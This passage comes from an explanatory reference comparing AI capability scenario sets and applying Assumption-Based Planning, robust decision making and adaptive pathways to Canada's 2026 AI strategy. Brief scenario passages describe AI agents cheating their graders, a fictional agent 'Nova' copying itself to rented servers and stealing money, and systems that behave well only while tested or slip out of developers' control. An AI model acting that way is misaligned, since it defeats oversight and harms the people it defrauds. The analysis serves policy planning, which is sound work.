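| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Define the tasks, review important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Set the direction and the limits |
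| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Collaborate where needed with AI that can revise its own goals |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so their days are 24 hours long. Two days means 48 hours of work, or six eight-hour working days.

On this measure, AI has moved through the scenarios quickly. The paper's four-hour ceiling for a stall was already out of date when it came out in February 2026, the month for which the British scenarios give a time horizon of 12 hours. Even the low end of the uncertainty around that measurement, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. By November the best public models had reached about a working week, close to the 2030 figure for Progress Slows. Reaching the 576 hours in Progress Continues would take just under four more doublings. That would happen in early 2029 at the old pace of one doubling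 every seven months, or around the start of 2028 at the recent pace.

This does not mean that a whole scenario has come true early. The Progress Slows scenario also requires AI that usually answers reliably, browses the web competently and handles simple interactions with several people at once, and METR's tasks are tidier than most work. The paper uses evidence only up to October 2025, and its projections are meant to be illustrative. A planner can keep the paper's four curves and start them from the latest measurement. A stall that began in December 2026 would leave governments with much more capable AI than the stall in the paper.

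The fastest scenario, Progress Accelerates, has its most advanced systems arriving in 2030 because it assumes that each doubling comes 10% faster, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". At 30% the same systems would arrive in 2027, at 3% in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. This ten-year range comes entirely from uncertainty about how much AI progress will speed up, which is also what forecasters disagree about most.

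The paper's eight variants, which describe AI that improves unevenly, have no equivalent in the British set. "Forgetful AI", for example, is creative and good at checking its own reasoning but can't durably learn anything that wasn't in its training data. In the benefits office, it could work through a complicated claim but repeat a mistake that a caseworker had corrected earlier that week. "Digital-Only AI" is good at computer work but weak in the physical world. A single capability score can't represent either variant, though a ministry of health or transport might care more about this unevenness than about the average.

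The two sets also differ on whether AI could stop improving. The OECD paper treats a plateau at roughly the 2025 level as plausible and compares it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The nine technical experts interviewed for the paper mostly described capability levels for 2030 that fit Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but some found a halt plausible and some found superintelligence plausible. The British set has no plateau scenario, and even in Slow Burn, AI improves for two more years before progress slows. A plateau looks less likely after the measurements of 2026, but it remains worth testing for any plan to spend money now on abilities that AI is expected to gain later.

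### Who controls AI in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives much more attention to politics. Its two main variables are whether AI speeds up its own development or levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings, as dated stories about invented companies.

In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data, and agents learn to cheat the software that grades them. One ending is a calm period in which people adapt to useful but limited AI. In the other, a last enormous training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and hackers remove its safeguards. In *Big AI*, a few American companies control capable agents that still need frequent guidance. In one ending, those companies hint that they will leave Europe unless it weakens its rules,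 and then start to suspend services there. This is similar to the access problem that the American government created in June 2026, but here companies cause it.

In *Diplomacy*, a user tells an AI agent called Nova to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova copies itself to rented servers and gathers about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before the authorities shut it down. The shock pushes governments to cooperate. In the better ending, an international treaty licenses advanced AI, taxes it at 25% and raises the permitted level of capability as safety improves. In the worse ending, a pause starts to break down. *Arms Race* ends in either open conflict or a long standoff between blocs. In *Take-off*, automated research leads to superintelligence.

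Some of these events have happened early. In the Diplomacy story, the most safety-conscious American developer announces in February 2029 that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. The two events are only roughly similar, because the fictional company also asks governments to ban models above a certain level, but the real pause suggests that the story's dates are too late.

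The Centre for Future Generations has published its working, which shows how much judgement goes into a set like this. It started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether powerful open-weight models exist. Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The team then removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and some of the removals are open to argument:

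- It ruled out an American-Chinese AI arms race unless AI has automated research, on the grounds that governments would otherwise not give AI such priority. Britain's Open Frontier has conflict, cyberwarfare and two rival AI blocs with capability at its lowest score.
- It dropped futures in which strong open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers. A reader who didn't know this could conclude that open models always end badly.
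- Where no international agreement exists, it ruled out any future in which one developer leads everyone by a year while the American lead over China is less than a year. These do conflict if the leader is American. If the leader is Chinese they don't, so the rule also removes a future that American and European planners might want to examine.

Another drawback of a yes-or-no question about a threefold speed-up is that the answer would not change until the threshold was crossed, however close it came. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. This measures something slightly different from the speed of research, but it suggests that a threefold speed-up is no longer remote.

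### The three sets side by side

| Set | What varies | What stays fixed | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Six factors, from capability to global cooperation | The UK government introduces no new policy | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Capability only | In the four main scenarios, each ability keeps improving at its usual rate relative to the others | AI equals people on most or all cognitive abilities by 2030, with superintelligence as a variant |
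| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress and concentration of control | No arms race without automated AI research | Automated research leads to superintelligence |

The OECD's set is the best starting point for questions about what AI will be able to do, and the British set for questions about public services. The Centre for Future Generations' set is the most useful to a foreign ministry. The sets are not independent checks on one another, because several people worked on more than one. Hobbs and Docherty, for example, gave the Centre feedback on its scenarios.

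### The assumptions inside the scenarios

None of the three sets gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that this kind of uncertainty can't be resolved by collecting more data or calculating odds, and departments given probabilities would be tempted to prepare only for the most likely future. But a department with a limited budget still has to decide how much weight to give each scenario, and without guidance it may treat them all as equally likely. Two of the five British scenarios are slowdowns, two are continuations and one is a take-off, so a reader could easily assign these outcomes probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, even though those proportions reflect only which scenarios were chosen.

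Leaving out British policy makes sense for a test, because a scenario that included the policy couldn't show what difference it made. But the omission makes every future look worse than it would probably be. The 2024 edition acknowledged that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The unemployment in Transformation Economy is therefore what might happen without a government response, and the Treasury shouldn't use it as a forecast.

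The scenarios with more adoption and displacement also depend on a less visible assumption, stated in an annex, that Britain keeps its access to the models. The document came out on 15 June 2026, three days after the American order cut British customers off from Fable 5. In Take-Off, allies wait for the best systems, but none of the five scenarios includes Britain losing a system that its public services already depend on.

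The set also generally ties higher capability to higher adoption, because more reliable AI is likely to earn more trust and have more uses. AI spreads at about the pace of electricity in Slow Burn, of smartphones in Augmented Growth, and faster than any earlier technology in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The scenario document acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if developers restricted access or if law and habit slowed uptake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this, and the models that companies were holding back in late 2026 are an example. A planner who wanted to test their view would have to write a sixth scenario.

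The set has a similar gap in security, because it contains no future in which capability rises to 3 and safeguards improve more slowly. In both futures where progress continues, AI systems generally act as intended, and the security scores are 4 and 5. Serious loss of control appears only in Open Frontier and Take-Off. But the break-ins of 2026 involved models that were improving quickly and were far from take-off, and METR's reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities.

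Users can change the set, as the health department did when it adapted the scenarios to its own work. The date of the take-off is probably the first thing to change. AI reaches that level in 2029 in the British scenario, but Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that it will do so before 2028. If a department used Take-Off as written to test a plan that ends in 2028, the take-off would come too late to affect the plan, and the department would pass it without having tested it against the hardest case.

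## How to stress-test a strategy, with Canada's as the example

Once a department has chosen its scenarios, it needs a way to find the parts of its plan that would fail in them. One method is *Assumption-Based Planning*, which RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, picks out those that matter most and could plausibly fail, and prepares for their failure. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", is a good example because it has some specific targets and runs long enough for AI to change a lot.

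### The Canadian plan and the case for it

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy on 4 June and presented slow AI adoption as the main danger. According to *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), Canada is among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale, which could drive its start-ups abroad and leave important parts of its AI industry under foreign control. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that only 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms the figure was about 8%, compared with 18% in France and 26% in Germany. The government expects wider use of AI to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 and to add about 3% to GDP.

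Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, argues that the benefits shouldn't go only to early adopters. In *Q&A* (Nichols, 2026), an interview with the technology site BetaKit, he compared the policy with bringing broadband to rural areas and giving every schoolchild a pencil. A pencil does nothing until a child uses it, so the comparison suits a tool-like system better than an agent.

Four measures from the strategy are worth testing:

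- *Business adoption*: raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, with $500 million in financing for smaller firms and another $500 million for regional programmes.
- *AI literacy*: offer free entry-level training to all Canadians and reach one million post-secondary students.
- *Certification*: create a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" to help people identify trustworthy products.
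- *Computing capacity*: support data centres under Canadian control, with a proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, and build a public supercomputer by 2031.

The measures vary widely in detail. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) called the document "light on timelines and details", and Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reported the same complaint from the opposition Conservatives and independent experts. The strategy covers certification in one sentence, which leaves open who would test the products, what they would test for and whether companies would have to take part.

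The plan for AI literacy training has become more specific since June. Solomon launched the training programme in September, and Friesen (2026), in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*, reported that its free courses would target up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers. The strategy had promised to train just over 3,000 teachers. If the programme's $13 million covers everyone, that is about $12 a person, enough for an online course but not for much time with an instructor.

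This unevenness affects the test because, as *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) warns, the more tentative a plan is, the less likely it is to reveal the assumptions behind its critical trade-offs. A planner has to guess what the certification measure will be before testing it.

### Step one: list the assumptions

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the method with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. Some of the plan's assumptions are obvious, such as good weather and the guest being free on Friday, but others are easy to miss, such as the guest liking seafood. The negation test is one way to find hidden assumptions in a strategy. The assumptions, ratings, signposts and actions in the Canada example are this reference's own analysis, not the Canadian government's.

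The government wants business adoption to bring "better work and more good jobs", so the measure assumes that firms will still need their workers after they adopt AI. It also assumes AI is useful enough for a small firm to pay for. The literacy courses are meant to help people recognise AI and judge its outputs, which assumes that beginners can learn to tell good outputs from bad. Certification assumes that the product a customer uses still behaves like the one the testers examined.

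A less obvious assumption behind the data centres is that good models will be available to run on the computers Canada controls. The government wants computing infrastructure that no foreign government can restrict or withdraw. Eight days after the launch, the American order cut everyone, including Canadians, off from Claude Fable 5. A Canadian data centre would not have helped, because Anthropic controls the model and had switched it off.

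Planners rarely find all their own assumptions. Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, since a fresh reader will often add one that seems obvious. Canada's critics have done much of this work already. The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) collected reactions within a day of the launch, and several of them identify beliefs that the measures depend on:

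- Vass Bednar of the Canadian SHIELD Institute, a policy institute, finds an assumption that literacy will make people trust AI. Bednar trusts an aeroplane because it is regulated and arrives where it should, without being an expert on aviation.
- Danica Pawlick-Potts of York University wants people who understand AI to be free to refuse it. If many of them did refuse, the literacy courses would work against the adoption target.
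- Blair Attard-Frost of the University of Alberta expects certification to be voluntary. A company whose product would fail could then simply not apply.
- Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University expects the "sovereign" data centres to be full of American hardware running American software.

The first two assumptions are about people rather than AI, but the plan depends on them just as much. McKelvey's point supports the assumption about models and extends it to chips. The government itself says Canada relies on foreign factories for the advanced chips AI needs.

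Hadrian Mertins-Kirkwood of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives makes the broadest objection. He argues in *Ottawa's AI strategy is a cynical bait-and-switch* (Calgary's Business) that the strategy never defines AI and treats it as "merely a tool". This is mostly right. The strategy does mention the growing use of agents and promises every post-secondary student access to one, but the same sentence calls these agents "personal AI tools". It also says AI systems "will make consequential decisions" in hiring, lending, healthcare and public services, and later promises a human in the loop for "meaningful decisions" in government. A department could read these statements together as permission to automate almost any decision it didn't consider meaningful.

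### Objections that a stress test can't settle

Many of the critics disagree with the government about what Canada should want. In The Walrus, the lawyer Cynthia Khoo objects that the government has asked how Canada should adopt AI before asking whether it should. Maroussia Lévesque, who researches AI governance at Harvard, wants a legal right to understand and contest AI decisions, and would replace huge data centres with smaller local ones that run models built for specific purposes. Wong, in *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news*, argues that the government is promoting AI adoption before working out how to govern it. By Wong's count, about $2.1 billion of the $2.3 billion goes to parts of the strategy that are not mainly about protecting or empowering people.

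The government answers that people won't use AI they distrust, so protection and adoption support each other. It also had a legal gap to fill. Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* notes that Parliament never passed the comprehensive AI law the previous Liberal government had proposed. By July ministers had tabled legislation on privacy, deepfakes and social media, which addresses part of the criticism. Attard-Frost's complaint still stands, because the strategy does not commit to a law on high-risk AI systems.

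The government holds that the principles should last while the means adapt. The strategy admits that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate and promises to "review and update this plan". That is more candid than most strategies, and sensible for a national document. But it sets no date for a review and names no event that would trigger one, so a minister could keep the promise without ever changing a measure.

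### Step two: pick out the assumptions that could bring the plan down

A load-bearing assumption needs attention if it is also *vulnerable*, meaning that it could plausibly fail within the plan's life. The plan's life ends in 2031 for most of the Canadian measures and in 2034 for business adoption. Dewar and colleagues require planners to name a plausible event or condition that would break an assumption before calling it vulnerable, so a general feeling that the future is uncertain is not enough.

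| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI still need their workers | Yes. Otherwise adoption could destroy the jobs it is meant to create | Yes. Agents may be able to do most remote work before 2031 |
| AI is useful enough for a small firm to pay for | Yes. Few firms would adopt it otherwise | Less so. Better and cheaper AI would strengthen it |
| A beginner can learn to judge AI's outputs | Yes. It is a main purpose of the courses | Yes. As AI improves, its remaining errors may be too subtle for a beginner |
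| Course material stays current for years | No. Updating an online course is cheap | Yes. New products appear every few months |
| A certified product stays as it was when tested | Yes. Otherwise the label misleads buyers | Yes. Suppliers already replace the models behind their products |
| Good models are available to run in Canadian data centres | Yes. The computers would lose much of their value | Yes. Developers could stop publishing open-weight models |
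| Canada will need far more computing power | Yes. Otherwise the centres would stand partly empty | Somewhat. Progress or adoption could slow |

The second assumption may be less safe than it looks. According to the strategy, 78% of the firms that don't use AI say they can't see how it would benefit what they sell. The government calls this a "translation problem" and expects practical applications to solve it. But some of those firms may be right. In The Walrus, Alissa Centivany and four colleagues point out that Canada's tax agency withdrew a chatbot that was wrong 67% of the time.

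Course material shows why the two ratings need to be separate. It will almost certainly go out of date, but someone can rewrite a lesson in a week, so the assumption that it will stay current doesn't need much attention. A planner who rated assumptions only by how likely they were to fail would spend too much time on this one.

### Steps three to five: signposts, shaping and hedging

A *signpost* is an observable event or measurement that shows an assumption is failing. A *shaping action* makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. In Dewar's dinner example, having an unreliable car repaired is a shaping action, and joining a breakdown service is a hedging action. Dewar finds shaping actions easier to think of, probably because hedging requires planners to imagine that their plan has already gone wrong.

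The table covers the assumption from each measure that most needs attention.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms still need their workers | In two surveys running, firms that use AI cut more jobs than similar firms that don't | Give subsidised loans only to firms with a plan to retrain staff | Prepare emergency income support that ministers can switch on |
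| A beginner can judge AI's outputs | People who have taken the course miss more than half of the errors planted in a test | Require AI products to show sources for factual claims | Fund advice services and appeals, so that people don't have to catch every error themselves |
| A certified product stays as tested | A certified product acts on an outside system without permission | Suspend the certificate after a major update until someone repeats the tests | Record where public bodies use each product, so that they can switch it off quickly |
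| Good models are available to run in Canada | Canadians lose a leading model for 30 days, or the best open-weight models fall a year behind | Negotiate guaranteed access with allies and developers | Keep a tested open-weight model ready for each essential service |

Thresholds are partly arbitrary. The American order in June lasted 18 days, so it would not have triggered a review under the 30-day threshold. That may be the right result, since few organisations depended on the model yet. An official who thinks the order should have prompted a review needs a lower threshold, and it is better to settle the number before another order is issued.

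Dewar and colleagues also warn that a signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. A company with a certified product has a good reason not to report that the product misbehaved, so the third signpost would work poorly if it relied on the company's own reports. It would work much better if customers and outside researchers could report incidents too.

The Canadian government has already planned some of these actions, though not under these names. It will support an inventory and shared library of open-source AI, which could become a hedge if someone tested the models on government work. The Sovereign Technology Alliance it launched with Germany in February 2026 is a shaping action. Canada's national statistics agency will track AI's effects on jobs, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute will get $50 million for work that includes tracking new risks. These bodies could supply most of the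 measurements in the table, but no minister has to act when a measurement turns bad.

Nobody has shown that plans perform better after this procedure. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method works, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's book offers anecdotes, such as one about a manufacturer that used the method in late 2000 and found that its plans relied on the economic boom continuing. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn. The downturn came before the company had finished, so it was less surprised but not fully prepared.

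### The four measures on three trajectories

A planner can now check each measure against the Government Office for Science's three capability trajectories for 2030. These ratings are also this reference's own analysis, and are based on Canada carrying out each measure as planned, without the extra actions above.

| Measure | Slowdown | Continuation | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business adoption, 60% by 2034 | *Partly works.* Existing AI still helps many firms, but reluctant ones have less reason to start | *Partly works.* The target looks reachable, but the jobs depend on whether firms keep people involved | *Fails.* Firms may well adopt AI, but mostly to replace staff |
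| AI literacy | *Works.* People still direct AI and review what it produces | *Partly works.* The courses need constant updating, and errors get harder to spot | *Mostly fails.* The courses may help people avoid scams, but not find work |
| Certification | *Works for simple products.* Testers can keep up, though agents remain difficult | *Works only with retesting.* A certificate soon describes an older product | *Fails.* A system might behave well only while someone is testing it |
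| Computing capacity | *Partly works.* Open-weight models come close to the best ones, but some centres may stand empty | *Works.* Demand is high, and good models are probably available | *Partly works.* Basic services keep running, but Canada still waits for the best systems |

Slower progress reduces demand for the data centres' computing power, but it also gives open-weight models time to catch up, so a centre in Quebec could run something close to the best AI in the world. In a take-off, Canada would have plenty of uses for the computers but might not have the most valuable models to run on them.

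A planner should test whether a measure would achieve its purpose, not just whether it would meet its target. In a take-off, Canada could reach its target of 60% business adoption and still lose far more than 250,000 jobs. A progress report that counted only the firms using AI would record this as a success.

The table doesn't show timing. The British scenarios have a take-off in 2029, so a student who finishes the literacy course in 2027 would use it at work for about two years before then. Other people could reasonably rate several entries differently. Someone who sees certification mainly as a way to help shoppers choose a photo editor would rate it higher than someone who worries about agents with access to bank accounts.

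### What the British exercises add

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. Its *policy stress test* is close to the table above but adds two questions: who would gain or lose in each future, and what the department should start, stop or change today. For Canada, answering the first question would mean separating a firm's owners from its employees in the take-off column.

In *backcasting*, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to find the steps that lead to it, separating what they control from what they can only influence. The method suits Canada's target of 60% of businesses using AI by mid-2034. The strategy reports that 14.5% of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026, up from the 12% that used it a year earlier. At that pace of 2.5 percentage points a year, the share would reach only about 35% by mid-2034. Reaching 60% would take 5.7 points a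 year, more than twice the recent pace.

A steady climb to 60% would pass 37% in mid-2030. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, so a lower figure in 2030 wouldn't prove that the plan had failed. But the strategy sets no interim target, so the government could go seven years without having to admit it was behind.

The third exercise tests a plan against *shocks*, which come in three types: the failure of a policy that officials expected to work, the end of a trend they expected to continue, and an event they didn't expect. The Office's example of the first type closely fits Canada's certification programme. Officials expect AI systems to pass agreed checks, but the checks might fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in every use. Losing access to American models would be a shock of the second type. Canada lost access very soon after the launch,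 so officials can use a real case.

Shocks are useful because they force people to decide what they would do right away, whereas a scenario usually describes where the world has ended up. For example, a benefits office that suddenly loses its AI supplier needs to know which claims its staff could handle by hand.

### Robust decision making

Five scenarios, or three columns in a table, cover very few of the ways the future could turn out. *Robust decision making* uses computers to examine many more. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a combination of Assumption-Based Planning, scenarios and other methods that tests strategies without trying to predict the future. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out four steps, which analysts repeat until the decision-makers settle on a strategy:

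1. Agree on the decision, the goals and the uncertainties.
2. Run a computer model of each policy in a large number of possible futures.
3. Look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Compare the trade-offs between policies, and use what was learned to design better ones.

Analysts may run the model thousands to millions of times. Lempert gives the example of the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan, which had to improve mobility and fairness while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases. Algorithms searched the results for combinations of conditions in which the plan would miss its goals.

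An invented example shows what this could add to the Canadian test. Suppose the data centres are worth building only if customers use at least 510 of their 850 megawatts (60%). Whether they do depends on two uncertain numbers, how much computing power Canadian businesses need and what share of it they insist on keeping under Canadian control, perhaps at a higher price.

| Total Canadian demand in 2030 | Share that must choose Canadian control |
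|---|---|
| 2,000 megawatts | 25.5% |
| 5,500 megawatts (an estimate the government cites) | 9.3% |
| 8,000 megawatts | 6.4% |

The plan fails when demand and the preference for Canadian control are both low. If demand reaches 5,500 megawatts, the plan needs less than a tenth of customers to care about Canadian control, but if demand reaches only 2,000, it needs a quarter. The capability trajectories help estimate demand but not how many customers care about Canadian control, so a test that relied on them alone would miss half of the problem. An official might therefore spend less time on AI forecasts and more time asking hospitals and banks what they would pay for Canadian control.

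A real analysis would vary dozens of numbers, including the price of electricity, the cost of chips and the quality of open-weight models. It would also need a good model of how they interact, and nobody has one for AI's effect on a national economy. The method works much better for quantities such as megawatts than for questions such as whether people can still understand what an agent is doing. It also takes specialists and months of work, so it makes most sense for expensive decisions that are hard to reverse.

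### Adaptive pathways

A government can also plan to change course. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) point out in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* that robust decision making can help planners find adaptive strategies, designed to evolve over time. The Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for this called *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners map out a sequence of actions, work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal, and decide in advance which would come next. For instance, a city might raise its sea wall now and keep land free for a barrier in case the sea rises beyond a certain level.

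This goes further than a signpost, which warns officials that something is wrong but may leave them to work out a response. A pathway for the Canadian data centres might look like this:

1. Build the first 400 megawatts.
2. If customers are using at least 60% of that by the end of 2028, build the rest.
3. If they are using less, stop building and offer the spare capacity to universities.
4. If the best open-weight models fall a year behind at any point, move the remaining money into guaranteed access to allied countries' models.

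The difficult part is acting early enough. The trigger must come at least as long before the failure as the next action takes. If a data centre takes two years to build, capacity for the end of 2030 needs a decision by the end of 2028, whatever the evidence looks like by then. Planners may have decades of warning with sea walls but only months with AI, so pathways suit the slower parts of a strategy, such as construction, better than they suit a measure like certification. For certification, the best preparation may be to give officials the legal power to suspend certificates the same day.

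Fixed rules also have drawbacks. Companies that bid for the first 400 megawatts would want a higher price if the government might cancel the other 450. And a minister who has publicly promised a world-leading computing programme will find it hard to stop halfway, even if the plan requires it.

### How the British health department changed the scenarios

General scenarios rarely fit one department's decisions. The UK Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios in three phases, and the Government Office for Science presents the work as a case study.

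In the first phase, the department stopped treating capability as an uncertainty and took advanced AI as given. It decided the important question was how the health and care system would deploy AI, govern it and get value from it. It also defined the other uncertainties more specifically. "Adoption", for example, became partly a question of whether using AI would build Britain's own abilities or lock hospitals into one company's platform.

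In the second phase, it kept three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended each further into the future. It examined all three from the same angles, including patients' experience, the workforce and equity, so that it could compare them. In the third phase, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible, and used their answers to revise the scenarios.

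The department treated AI capability as fixed, which left time to discuss other questions. Without that assumption, a group of hospital managers could easily spend a whole workshop arguing about when AI will match a doctor and never discuss who would own the patient data. The interviews also gave people who run services a chance to say that a scenario made no sense in a hospital.

However, both of the scenarios the department dropped were slowdowns. Suppose a hospital plans to train fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans by 2032. In all three remaining scenarios, AI is good enough to make that plausible. Only a slowdown would show what happens if the AI arrives late and the hospital is short of radiologists, who take many years to train. One of the dropped scenarios, Open Frontier, also had cheap open-weight models everywhere and attackers generally at an advantage, which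 matters because hackers often target hospitals.

The department may have had good reasons. Even the slowest British scenario includes AI much stronger than today's, and the department wanted to examine the pressures that advanced AI would create. With little extra work, it could still have tested the final plan once against Slow Burn. The case study describes the method but not the results, so it is impossible to tell whether that would have changed anything.

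### Scenario scrutiny

The methods so far test a plan against a set of futures. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* instead starts with a policy, whose proposer has to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each stage, the writer asks what happens next and whether the people, companies and governments in the story are acting on their incentives. Writing such a story shows only that the policy has met a minimum standard, but being unable to write one is a strong warning.

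One of the group's examples is retraining. In earlier waves of automation, workers moved into new kinds of jobs, so a government might plan to retrain people again. That plan fails if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for. In the story, AI automates all knowledge work, and office workers move into manual jobs or ones where customers want a human. The writer then has to say whether there are enough of those jobs, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do the manual ones.

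Another example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the story, set in 2027, an American company is using an AI system internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, but it isn't sure that the system shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control of the system, or stop and lose its lead. The liability law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to help with this choice. The group accepts that such a law could still be useful against criminal misuse, or as part of a larger package.

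Canada's AI literacy programme does better in a scenario about fraud than in one about jobs. In the first, a student takes the free course in 2027 and learns how easily AI can copy a voice. A year later, the student's grandfather gets a desperate call for money from what sounds like the student, remembers being told about voice copying, and hangs up. In the second, an accounting student takes the same course and graduates in 2030, when a small firm can rent an AI agent that does a junior accountant's work for a fraction of the salary. Knowing how to use AI doesn't get the student hired. The fraud scenario works at almost any speed of AI progress, but the strategy presents the courses largely as a way to build a skilled workforce.

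The AI Futures Project admits four costs:

- Readers may argue about details that don't matter, because a story doesn't show which parts its author is confident about.
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and ministers are short of time.
- Writing in detail can make authors more confident than they should be, even when they have skipped over the parts they don't understand.
- Authors can become attached to one future. Even their best guess may be unlikely, so a policy should also work in others.

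The group thinks the last of these is perhaps the biggest risk, and its own retraining and liability examples illustrate it. Both are set in futures where AI becomes extremely capable, as the group expects. A Canadian official who borrowed them would learn a lot about the take-off column but nothing about half-empty data centres. Writing at least one story for each trajectory would fix this, and the group says even a single page is better than nothing.

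## Which policy choices hold up across capability trajectories

Stress tests show that nearly every policy fails in some future, so a government needs a way to choose between policies that fail in different futures. A *robust policy* performs acceptably across the futures considered, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Robustness is one of several standards a government could use, and different standards may lead it to choose different policies.

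### Four standards for choosing

Suppose a government is deciding how benefits offices should supervise AI. Under a *fixed sign-off duty*, a caseworker must approve every decision. Under *outcome duties*, each office must keep its rate of wrong decisions below a set level and prove it through independent audits. This option also lets a regulator tighten the rules quickly, for instance by limiting what AI agents may do. The government could also *wait* and pass no new rule for now. The scores in the table are invented, and higher is better.

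| Policy | Slowdown | Continuation | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sign-off duty | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Outcome duties | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Waiting | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Caseworker sign-off does well in a slowdown, when staff have time to read each file and can still tell when the system is wrong. It does badly when they face too many decisions or can no longer follow them. Outcome duties score lower in a slowdown because the office pays auditors to find errors that its own staff would have caught. They lose points in a take-off because auditors, like caseworkers, struggle to keep up.

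- *Best in every future*: no policy passes, since sign-off wins in a slowdown and outcome duties win in the other two futures. But sign-off beats waiting in all three, so the government can rule out waiting whatever it expects from AI.
- *Acceptable in every future*: the government sets a minimum score. If the minimum is 5, only outcome duties pass. If it is 6, nothing does.
- *Smallest maximum regret*: *regret* is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. Outcome duties have a regret of 2 in a slowdown (8 minus 6) and none elsewhere, so they win.
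- *Highest expected value*: the government multiplies each score by the probability of that future and adds up the results.

Sign-off scores 2 points better than outcome duties in a slowdown and 4 points worse in either a continuation or a take-off, so the government can compare their expected values using only the probability of a slowdown. If *p* is that probability, sign-off's expected advantage is 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is more than two-thirds. The measurements of 2026 give the government little reason to be that confident of a slowdown.

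Each standard has a weakness. Expected value needs probabilities that nobody can supply with much confidence. Acceptability depends on where the government sets the minimum. Ranking policies by their largest regret can give a different result when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser proposes scrapping all checks, which scores 11 in a slowdown and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 7, so it isn't chosen. But it raises the best slowdown score to 11, which increases the largest regret of outcome duties to 5 and leaves sign-off's at 4, so sign-off now ranks first even though neither policy has changed.

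The scores matter at least as much as the standard. If a new tool helped caseworkers check decisions faster, sign-off's score under continuation might rise from 3 to 6. An official who ruled out a take-off would then prefer sign-off if they put the chance of a slowdown above one-third.

### How one organisation cut forty options to twenty

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used its own five scenarios to look for robust European policies. *AI Preparedness* starts with more than forty options, mostly from CFG's earlier work. Seven staff members independently scored each option from 1 to 3 on urgency, political tractability (how easily it could win support) and difficulty. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario, said how confident they were in recommending it, and voted for their top ten.

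CFG kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios. The twenty range from common rules for Europe's capital markets to a jointly run research institute, a "CERN for AI".

CFG acknowledges that the scores rest on judgement and that the method ignores how the options depend on one another. That omission matters because CFG also tells governments not to pick and choose from the list, since missing parts undermine the whole. It argues, for example, that Europe can't credibly use its strength in chip-making equipment as leverage while it depends on imported energy. If so, an option's value depends on whether governments adopt others, and the scores don't account for that.

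### Robustness or agreement

Seven colleagues may agree on an option because it is robust or because they share assumptions. They work for the organisation that wrote the scenarios and drew up the list, so their scores are not independent of one another.

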